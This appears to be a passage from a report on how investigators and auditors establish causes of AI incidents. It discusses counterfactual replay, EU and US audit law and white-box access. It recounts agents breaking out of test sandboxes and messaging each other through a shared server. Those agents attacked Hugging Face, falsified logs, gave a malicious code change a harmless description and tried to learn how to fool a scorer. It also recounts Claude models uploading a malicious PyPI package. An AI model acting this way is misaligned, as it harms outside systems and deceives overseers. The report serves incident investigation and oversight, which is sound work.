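An investigator who has the original random choices can ask what would have happened in that run if the direction had been suppressed. One way to choose a token at random is to add a random number to every token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose "delete" has a logit of 2.0 and draws 0.3, while "ask" has a logit of 1.5 and draws 0.6. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the model writes "delete". Suppose also that suppressing the direction lowers the logit for "delete" to 1.6. With the same random numbers, the totals are 1.9 and 2.1, and the model writes "ask", so the direction was necessary for "delete" in this run.

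Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025) build on this method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. When nobody has saved the random numbers, they draw new ones that would have produced the observed text and reuse them with the edited model. An investigator who did this many times would get a probability that the edit would have changed the outcome, instead of a yes or no. That probability would depend on assuming that the original program used random numbers to choose tokens the same way the method does. A program that used them differently could give each token the same probability as the original and still respond differently to the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that common ways of editing a model had considerable side effects on its text, so even with an exact replay, an investigator can mistake a side effect of the edit for the effect of the direction.

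A saved seed doesn't guarantee that the original run can be reproduced. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the numbers, and a server may change that order depending on how many requests it is handling. Horace He and colleagues explain in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that this can change a model's answer even when it always picks the most likely token. An investigator should therefore check that an unedited replay reproduces the transcript word for word before trying an edited one.

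Incidents involving agents are also harder to replay because agents act on the outside world. The investigator can feed recorded tool outputs back to the model until it does something different from the original run. After that, there is no record of how a website or server would have replied, so somebody has to simulate the replies. A replay can therefore show whether the agent would have sent a particular command at that point, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent would have caused the same damage an hour later.

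### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far an investigation can get without internal evidence. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared server. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

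OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the investigators found in a total of six days on site. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed.

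The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had included all three in a July post about investigating a model's propensities after an incident. The inquiry could therefore describe what the agents did far better than explain why they were disposed to do it.

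The records were good evidence about the sequence of events. To check that their transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. OpenAI's first selection of about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, would not have supported that conclusion. After the investigators noted its limits, OpenAI supplied a much larger set.

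The investigators had no comparable way to test explanations. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They couldn't question the model, continue a transcript from the moment an agent joined the attack, or suppress anything inside the model. Their final analysis used the transcripts and messages but no activations. The agents had also falsified some of the logs.

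There was too much text for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. Using an unrelated model for part of the analysis would have been a simple check.

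### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI published its own technical report on the attack, and the two reports differ on the agents' main goal. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use.

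Both accounts may be true of different agents, or of the same agents at different times. Someone with access to the model could test this by continuing transcripts from the point where agents joined the attack. In some runs, the messages would suggest that Hugging Face held solutions but nothing about the scorer. In others, they would suggest that it held information about the scorer but no solutions. If agents joined much more often in one condition, that would be better evidence of their motive than their written reasoning. This experiment doesn't require interpreting the model's activations.

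OpenAI also investigated the causes further than the outside inquiry could. It blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. The association is strong, but unsolved tasks may differ from the rest in other ways. OpenAI could test its explanation by repairing some of the impossible tasks and running the same agents on them.

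OpenAI based its account of the models' behaviour on a review of reasoning, actions and outputs from training and evaluation, and reports no analysis of activations. It found that attempts to probe the surroundings had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and had sometimes been rewarded. This is evidence about how the tendency developed. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

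In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software it uses for customers could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If those experiments matched the original conditions, Tian and Pearl's formula would give a probability of at least 0.99 that an attack that occurred without the customer set-up would not have occurred with it. That would be a stronger causal result than most interpretability studies offer, and an engineer could act on it. But it wouldn't explain why the models attacked when the set-up was absent, and it may not apply to agents that had already read hundreds of messages encouraging them.

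Necessity is also harder to test when several agents are involved. On July 9, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent did the same independently that night. Suppressing whatever led the first agent to break out would not have stopped the second. If an investigator tested the agents one at a time, each might appear unnecessary for the attack, just as disabling one attention head may have no effect when another takes over. The investigator would have to apply the same edit to all the agents and rerun the whole group.

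### An investigation that read activations

Anthropic used internal evidence in its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all run by security companies to check new packages.

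The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this as the likely explanation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own words.

Several experiments led to this change. Anthropic showed the outputs of the model's tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then reran the model from the point just before it committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs.

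This counts against the idea that the model acted only because it had failed to notice that the internet might be real, but it is little evidence about what caused the original run. When both rates are 45%, Tian and Pearl's limits are 0 and 1. The added signs might have made no difference to any run, or they might have stopped the action in some runs and caused it in as many others. Only a replay with the original random choices could narrow that down.

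When told bluntly that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Together, the results suggest that the model needed near certainty of danger, not just hints, before it would stop.

Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model hadn't written down. Its activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words, indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called it simulated. A second tool compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a particular word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2% in a matched control, so the control accounts for about 70% of the signal.

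Anthropic says this evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. That seems right. The researchers read the activations without changing them, so they can't say whether any hidden doubt affected the upload. When the verbalizer described the model as "building a justification for continuing", it may just have been describing the text, in which the model was arguing that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether any doubt mattered, Anthropic could strengthen the "this is real" signal at the point where the model chose the upload, and count how often it went ahead.

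A second case had a similar weakness. When Anthropic asked an internal research model whether it would continue against a real target, the verbalizer showed persistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 responses where the model said no but carried on anyway. It showed none in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The comparison is sensible, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the second group. If that group had only 15 responses and the same rate of rationalisation, it would contain no such signs about half the time.

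Written reasoning can also mislead another model that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it saw the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results. This finding supports Wijk and colleagues' concern that an AI analyst could adopt the perspective of the agent it is studying.

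### A rare event with a clear cause

The internal research model also gave an example of a rare event with an identifiable cause. During its test, it broke into a stranger's system, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This was less reassuring than it looked, because when Anthropic repeatedly continued the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

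The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one or made other identifying details look fake. Because it stopped 5.5% of the time with the original details and 0% with the altered ones, the lower limit for the probability of necessity is 1. The signs of a real company were therefore necessary for the model to stop, though they were usually not enough. This conclusion depends on the rate with altered details being truly zero. If it were 1%, the lower limit would fall to about 0.82.

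Anthropic also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning. The model always stopped after a sentence stating that the target was real and always continued after one stating that it was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text had some effect by itself. Without that control, an investigator might have attributed the whole change to the sentence's content.

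These findings came from editing text, as did the clearest result about Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model acted against the company in about 69% of continued runs. Adding a record showing that the company was real barely changed this rate, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero, so the model's mistake was mainly about permission. In each of these incidents, Anthropic learned more from continuing edited transcripts than from reading activations. It says it trusts the models' reasoning and answers to questions most, however, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

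None of this explained where the behaviour came from. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in Claude Mythos 5's training and didn't find one. It did find that a version trained with more exercises in respecting limits was less prone to biased reasoning, which is a finding about the model's tendencies. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. Those terms give it a better chance of examining causes than six days and seven fixed questions did.

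### What investigators need preserved

Later investigators can only do these experiments if someone keeps the right material. The requirements follow from what each kind of test uses.

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The weights of the exact version, including unreleased and intermediate versions | Recomputing the activations, and testing edits on the model that caused the harm |
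| The full context at every step, including system prompts, summaries and messages from other agents | Putting the model back in the position it was in |
| Tool outputs, with times | Replaying an agent's run until it does something different |
| Random seeds, sampling settings and details of the serving software | Asking what would have happened in that particular run |
| Any SAEs, probes or verbalizers trained for that version | Checking the developer's internal evidence without training new tools |

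Developers don't have to store activations, because an investigator can recalculate them from the text and the weights, apart from small rounding differences. Storing them would take far more space than storing the text. If a model produces 10,000 numbers per token in each of 100 layers, at two bytes per number, the activations take up 2 megabytes per token. For a transcript of a million tokens, they would take up 2 terabytes, while the text would take up only a few megabytes.

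Recomputing activations only requires a model to process an existing transcript, without writing anything or using tools, so with a dangerous model it is less risky than running the agent again. OpenAI could use an isolated computer to allow this analysis of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it moved that model's weights to restricted storage, so they appear to survive. Suppressing a direction and continuing the transcript would be riskier than recomputing activations, because the model would choose new actions.

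A complete conversation log may not show what the model could see. Long-running agents periodically replace their earlier context with a summary, so an investigator who restores the full conversation gives the model information it no longer had at the time. In one case, the share of answers in which Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world impact rose from almost zero to about 40% after such a summary.

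Gaps in ordinary records also slow investigators down and leave them less certain. The transcripts from OpenAI had start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them, then checked their method against 20 exact times OpenAI provided. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had been reset.

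Companies have to keep this material long enough for someone to notice the incident. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident. Because the company still had that version, it could question the model about what it had done. A company that deletes intermediate versions after release would have only the transcript.

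### The comparison with aviation

Aircraft accident investigators can't rerun a crash either, and they reach conclusions without certainty. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally ends an investigation by stating the "probable cause" of the accident. This term has no numerical threshold and is unrelated to the "probable cause" that police need for an arrest. The board weighs the physical evidence, recordings, tests and records, and explains which account the evidence best supports.

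The board can also be more certain about one part of an explanation than another. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the board concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited. It could not determine for certain what had ignited the vapour, but named a short circuit outside the tank as the most likely source. An AI investigator could likewise report that a model ignored clear evidence before it acted, but be less certain about the internal state that led the model to ignore it.

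Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules for aircraft investigations, also recognises contributing factors, including conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely. In the invented case of the deleted files, the fall from 40 deletions to 10 would be enough to call activity along the specified direction a contributing factor, without proof that the direction was necessary in the particular run. The investigator would have to describe the factor in those terms, since the experiment doesn't justify calling it "disregard for the user".

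This lower standard suits aviation because its investigations exist to prevent accidents, and Annex 13 keeps them separate from decisions about blame. Engineers can fix several possible causes at once, and an unnecessary fix usually does less harm than a missed cause. But if an investigation finds that a model knowingly deceived its operators, a company might use that finding to shift responsibility away from its own failure to secure a test.

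Aviation investigators also have more control over their evidence. US rules require an airline to preserve the wreckage and records after an accident, and the NTSB decides what to examine. Wijk and colleagues asked OpenAI for more data and received it, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information.

For the upload to PyPI, an aviation-style finding could name the open internet connection as a cause, since Claude Mythos 5 could not have reached PyPI without it. It could also name the model's readiness to continue despite signs that the internet was real, which the edited transcripts support as a cause. The verbalizer's output hints that the model privately doubted it was in a simulation, but the finding would list this only as a possibility for further testing.

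## Whether internal evidence meets the standard of a regulatory audit

An auditor usually has to conclude whether a company met a requirement, whereas an accident board can name a suspected cause and leave it for further testing. The value of evidence about a model's internals in an audit therefore depends on what the rules require. The EU's AI Act and the new audit laws in Illinois and California don't require a developer to prove which mechanism inside a model produced a behaviour, although EU law lets officials look for that mechanism.

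### What EU law requires

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants. Under *Article 92*, as published by the Commission, the office may evaluate a model itself if the provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, evaluation builds on the office's power to demand information, which is backed by fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

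Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. Source code reveals little about a network's mechanisms because it describes how to train and run the network, while what the network learned is in its weights. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access can also include the weights and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, so examiners could run ablation and patching experiments themselves. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the examiners did. Otherwise, the provider could learn which features they had tested and train the next version to pass the same tests.

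The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission does not have to study a model's internals. If it based a finding on them, the provider could contest it. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and outside technical experts it hires can usually see the unredacted file. They would presumably look for missing controls and rival explanations. In an emergency, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding (one that appears justified before a full examination) to order interim measures such as keeping a model off the market.

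The rules on serious incidents concern causes, but not specifically internal ones. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. For high-risk systems, such as those used to assess creditworthiness, Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would protect the material an investigator needs for a replay.

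Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Incident reports under the code should be more detailed and include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. The prompts, logs and test results could supply all of this. The code doesn't require a mechanism claim, but a developer who submitted one would have to meet the code's standard that evaluations be valid and reproducible.

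### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right was due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the duties for the systems covered by the right until 2 December 2027, so people may not be able to rely on it before then.

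EU data protection law already gives people a related right. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. The ruling, as quoted by the data protection site datenschutz notizen, entitles a person to an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

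The words "actually applied" don't necessarily demand a claim about mechanism. The Society for Computers and Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the court said it could be appropriate to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, and that merely handing over an algorithm isn't enough. Suppose an applicant scores 480 and needs 500. If the company reruns the assessment with one missed payment removed and the score rises to 510, the applicant has reason to challenge the record of that payment. The company can run this test without knowing which part of the model processed the payment.

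The ruling does exclude a plausible explanation made up after the decision. A bank that used a language model to assess applicants couldn't safely pass on the model's own explanation without checking it. Analyzing activations might help with the check, but changing facts in the application to see how the assessment changes would usually be simpler and easier for a court to follow. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses the claim, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

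### Illinois and California

Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York have no such requirement. From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power must hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

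Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own published safety framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's "internal controls", an auditing term for a company's procedures and the people responsible for them, not the inside of a model. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. Whether these include weights and activations will depend largely on what the developer commits to in its framework. If a developer writes that it checks every model for hidden deception with a particular probe, the auditor has a reason to examine the probe.

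Internal evidence could be more relevant to another part of the law, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." One kind is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In a case like the cover-ups Anthropic studied in Claude Mythos Preview, a developer might use feature labels to decide whether an action was deceptive. But a transcript could be enough to support a reasonable belief that such an incident occurred. The developer has to report within 72 hours of forming that belief, and the report needs only a short, plain description.

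The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that published "we have removed the model's capacity for deception" based on only one steering experiment would risk breaking the law as well as being wrong.

California adopted a voluntary approach with SB 813 in September 2026. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a flexible framework for independent assessments. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates expert "independent verification organizations", which must set out their metrics and methods when they apply. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the standards identified under the law is relevant evidence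 but doesn't settle the case.

A companion law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register, and must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of their methods. Their reports must describe what they didn't assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. An auditor who accepted a claim about a model's internal mechanism without access to the weights would have to disclose that gap.

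### How auditors grade evidence

Auditors report both a conclusion and how much confidence a reader can have in it. The International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000, which covers subjects other than past financial statements, sets out two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the company complied in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the company had failed to comply. The American accounting standards mentioned in AB 1405 make a similar distinction, calling the two kinds of work an examination and a review.

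At both levels, auditors need evidence that is sufficient in amount and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. A large amount of evidence can't make up for poor quality. For example, the three results that supported the wrong explanation of Makelov and colleagues' three-value network would not help an auditor choose between that explanation and the true one.

In the hospital case, an experiment that raises the "user is a clinician" feature far above its normal strength is relevant only to whether the feature can affect warnings. The evidence would be more reliable if the auditor ran the experiment than if the developer supplied a chart of the results.

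An auditor also needs suitable criteria, which should let different auditors reach reasonably consistent conclusions about the same facts. The claim "this mechanism produces the behaviour" currently fails that condition, as Mahale's thousands of conflicting analyses of GPT-2 small suggest. A narrower claim could meet it. For example, the developer might state that on 2,000 specified conversations with missing warnings, setting the feature to zero restores the warning in at least 80%, while doing the same to any of 20 matched control features restores it in no more than 10%. Two auditors with the same weights, prompts and code should get nearly the same figures, so an auditor could give reasonable assurance about that statement. The assurance wouldn't cover the feature's label, other conversations or the claim that nothing else causes missing warnings.

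Limited assurance could mislead readers here. After a brief search, an auditor may accurately report that "nothing came to our attention to suggest a hidden mechanism", but a reader could easily take this as evidence that the model has no such mechanism.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. Readers would learn more about the auditor's access from this scale than from the two accounting levels, but it wouldn't define what counts as proof of a mechanism.

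### Whether a US court would hear the evidence

If a lawsuit follows an incident, a judge may have to decide whether an expert can present a mechanism claim to a jury. In federal courts, the main guide is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court listed factors a judge can consider, including whether the method is testable and has been tested, its known or potential error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. No single factor decides the matter. Under the current wording of Rule 702, the side presenting the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that the expert reliably applied a reliable method to the facts.

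Testing is the easiest factor for a mechanism claim to satisfy. The expert can predict the effect of ablating a component, run the experiment with a matched control, and say which result would have counted against the claim.

The error rate is much harder to establish. Researchers can measure one on networks whose mechanisms they know, and auditing games give success rates for finding planted behaviours, but nobody knows how well either figure carries over to a production model. Even a well-measured rate could mislead a jury. Suppose 90% of true mechanism claims and 10% of false ones pass a test, and the developer has tried it on 1,000 candidate features, of which 50 really contribute to the behaviour. Then 45 of the 50 true claims and 95 of the 950 false ones will pass, so only 32% of the 140 passing claims will be true. The expert could still honestly testify that the test rejects false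 claims 90% of the time, so the court would need to know how many candidates the developer tried.

Peer review partly supports the use of internal evidence. Many papers on patching and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have passed it, but a developer's analysis of its own model after an incident usually hasn't. Approval of a general method also doesn't show that someone used it properly in a particular case.

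Acceptance depends on how broadly the expert states the claim. Researchers widely use activation patching to show that a component can affect an output. But they disagree about when a patched direction counts as the model's own mechanism and whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are the right units of analysis. A careful expert would therefore testify to the measured effect without labeling what produced it.

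The Supreme Court added in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. Concluding that "the model knowingly deceived its operators" because "suppressing this direction reduced deletions" would leave such a gap.

State courts can apply different tests from federal courts. Illinois courts ask whether a new scientific method is generally accepted in its field, and California courts use a similar test alongside a broader review of the expert's reasoning. Acceptance among researchers could therefore matter even more in these states, the two with new laws on AI auditing, than in a federal court.

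A regulator is not bound by any of these tests when it is only deciding what to investigate, but they matter more when it imposes a penalty that a company can challenge.

### The case for white-box access

An auditor can't run any of these experiments without access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access.

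| Access | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs they choose | Run test questions and search for harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Use that information to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its weights | Ablate, patch, steer and retrain the model |
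| White-box | Full access, including the weights | Do the same work on their own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to data or decisions, and design better tests |

With black-box access, auditors have to guess which inputs matter. They also can't see which part of a system produced an output. If the hospital's assistant always adds a warning during an audit, the model may be writing it, or a separate filter may be adding it afterwards, in which case the warning could disappear if the hospital later changes the filter. A developer that learns the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

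With white-box access, auditors can use gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input would change the output, to search systematically for inputs that cause failures. They can also retrain the model briefly to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show, and study its mechanisms.

The case for giving auditors access to a model's internals is therefore stronger than the case for relying on claims about its mechanisms. When auditors use gradients to find a harmful input, anyone can check the result by entering that input and observing the model's behaviour. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, retraining revealed hidden abilities but didn't reliably show which models were sandbagging. Casper and colleagues also expect interpretability to give stronger assurance about what a model knows and can do. Later auditing games only partly support that prediction, since several tools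 for examining internals added little or nothing to ordinary questioning.

Casper and colleagues also conclude that every audit report should state what access the auditors had and what methods they used, because a clean result from a week of black-box questions means something different from one obtained with access to the weights and training data. Regulators could adopt this requirement whatever they think of interpretability.

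### Security and trade secrets

Developers have resisted deeper access. While lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for source code than for weights.

Security is a more serious objection. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of a model's safeguards, so a leak from an auditor could do more damage than the fault under investigation. Weights, training methods and internal tools are also valuable to competitors.

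Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections. Auditors can run experiments on the model through an interface that returns results but never releases the weights. They can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, and they can accept legal duties of confidentiality, as auditors in other industries do. Under the EU regulation, the Commission's experts must maintain security protocols, and any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months are taken into account.

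Some confidentiality protections make claims about a model's internal mechanisms harder to verify. The Illinois law lets developers insist on review at their premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. An auditor can check a policy document under those conditions, but a patching result depends on the prompts, the ablation method and the scoring formula, so a second auditor needs all of them to repeat it. The developer could keep the auditor's code, inputs and results in sealed storage on its premises so that a later examiner could rerun the analysis there.

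White-box access also requires more than the weights. If a developer's claim depends on an SAE that took months to train, the auditor needs that SAE, or the time and computing power to train another. Training another is a better check, because SAEs trained separately can learn different features.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

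Evaluators who are present throughout training could solve some of the problems that visiting auditors face. They could record a mechanism claim before the developer tests it, see failed experiments, and examine intermediate versions of the model before anyone deletes them. They would also know how many candidate features the developer had tried, which is the number missing from the error rate calculation. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, had six days and couldn't run the model.

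A voluntary commitment can change, however, and the value of these arrangements depends on their terms. Evaluators need to be able to choose their own experiments and publish findings the company dislikes. People who spend months with a research team may also adopt its assumptions. Someone who helped the developer design a probe shouldn't later certify it, and AB 1405 likewise forbids registered auditors from evaluating their own work.

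### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI also proposed safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long used them. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which claims would fail if a piece of evidence were wrong.

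This format suits claims about mechanisms because it gives developers a place to state their identification assumptions. A developer might argue that its monitor will catch deceptive plans because it reads a particular direction in the activations. The developer would then need evidence that the direction is active in every kind of deceptive plan the claim covers, that training can't move the information elsewhere, and that the monitor doesn't depend on words a model could avoid.

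Before a training run, the new model doesn't exist, so all the internal evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models. In Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, the effects of individual features changed even during the training of one model. This evidence could support a plan to monitor the run and conditions for stopping it, but claims about the finished model's mechanisms would have to wait until the developer could test them.

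### A traceable record of what researchers know

Auditors also need an agreed account of which interpretability methods work. Research papers are a poor substitute because they aren't updated when later work corrects them. Lan and colleagues cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions. A third study later found that both were only partly right, so an auditor who had read just one of the first two would have been misled.

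One proposed review system would work alongside ordinary peer review. Researchers could use a shared platform to post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and to revise their conclusions, at any time. Experts would turn the practices that held up into guidelines and protocols for auditors. A tracking system would link each claim to the arguments and results it depends on.

The tracking could work like a product recall. Suppose a certificate for the hospital's assistant cites a finding about the clinician feature, and the finding relies on an ablation method that assumes replacing activations with their averages doesn't disturb other parts of the model. If someone later shows that this assumption fails for that type of model, the system could identify every finding and certificate that depends on it. At present, an auditor would have to notice the new paper and work out the consequences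 alone.

This proposal addresses a gap in the law. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and hardly any exist for claims about internal mechanisms. Guidelines could specify which controls to use, which ablation methods are acceptable and how to report failed tests. They could also give courts better evidence of what researchers accept.

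The paper calls for such a platform to be built, so the platform's benefits are untested. It would need results that companies often keep private, and someone would have to pay experts to maintain it. Continuous revision is also hard to reconcile with audits, which judge a company against the criteria in force on a particular date. Numbering the versions of the guidelines would help, as would a rule for deciding when a change is serious enough to reopen an old certificate.

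### Three uses in an audit

Auditors could use internal evidence to find a fault, to support a finding they made by other means, or to certify that a fault is absent. These uses need very different amounts of proof.

Finding a fault requires the least internal evidence, because the auditor can confirm the fault in another way. If an SAE feature suggests that the hospital's assistant treats medical vocabulary as proof of expertise, the auditor can write matched conversations with and without that vocabulary and compare how many warnings the assistant gives in each set. If the feature's label is wrong, the auditor will have wasted an afternoon. The auditor doesn't have to understand the rest of the model, because one confirmed failure shows that the fault exists.

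Internal evidence can support another finding only if the connection between the internal signal and the fault is known. Suppose behavioural tests lead an auditor to think that a model is 80% likely to recognise when it is being tested, which is odds of 4 to 1. A probe gives a positive result for 60% of models that recognise tests and 20% of models that don't, so a positive result is three times as likely if the model recognises tests. The odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. This calculation is valid only if the probe adds independent information. If the probe and the behavioural tests both respond to the artificial wording of the prompts, the auditor has counted the same evidence twice. The 60% and 20% figures must also come from models already known either to recognise tests or not to.

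Certifying that a fault is absent is much harder, because the claim covers every part of the model that could produce the fault, on every input within the certificate's scope. Suppose a model issues a destructive command whenever a certain internal score exceeds 5. Researchers have explained part of the network and proved that this part never adds more than 3 to the score. The model is safe only if the rest of the network never adds more than 2. Showing that the unexplained part adds 0.1 on average doesn't help, because it might add 4 on one rare input.

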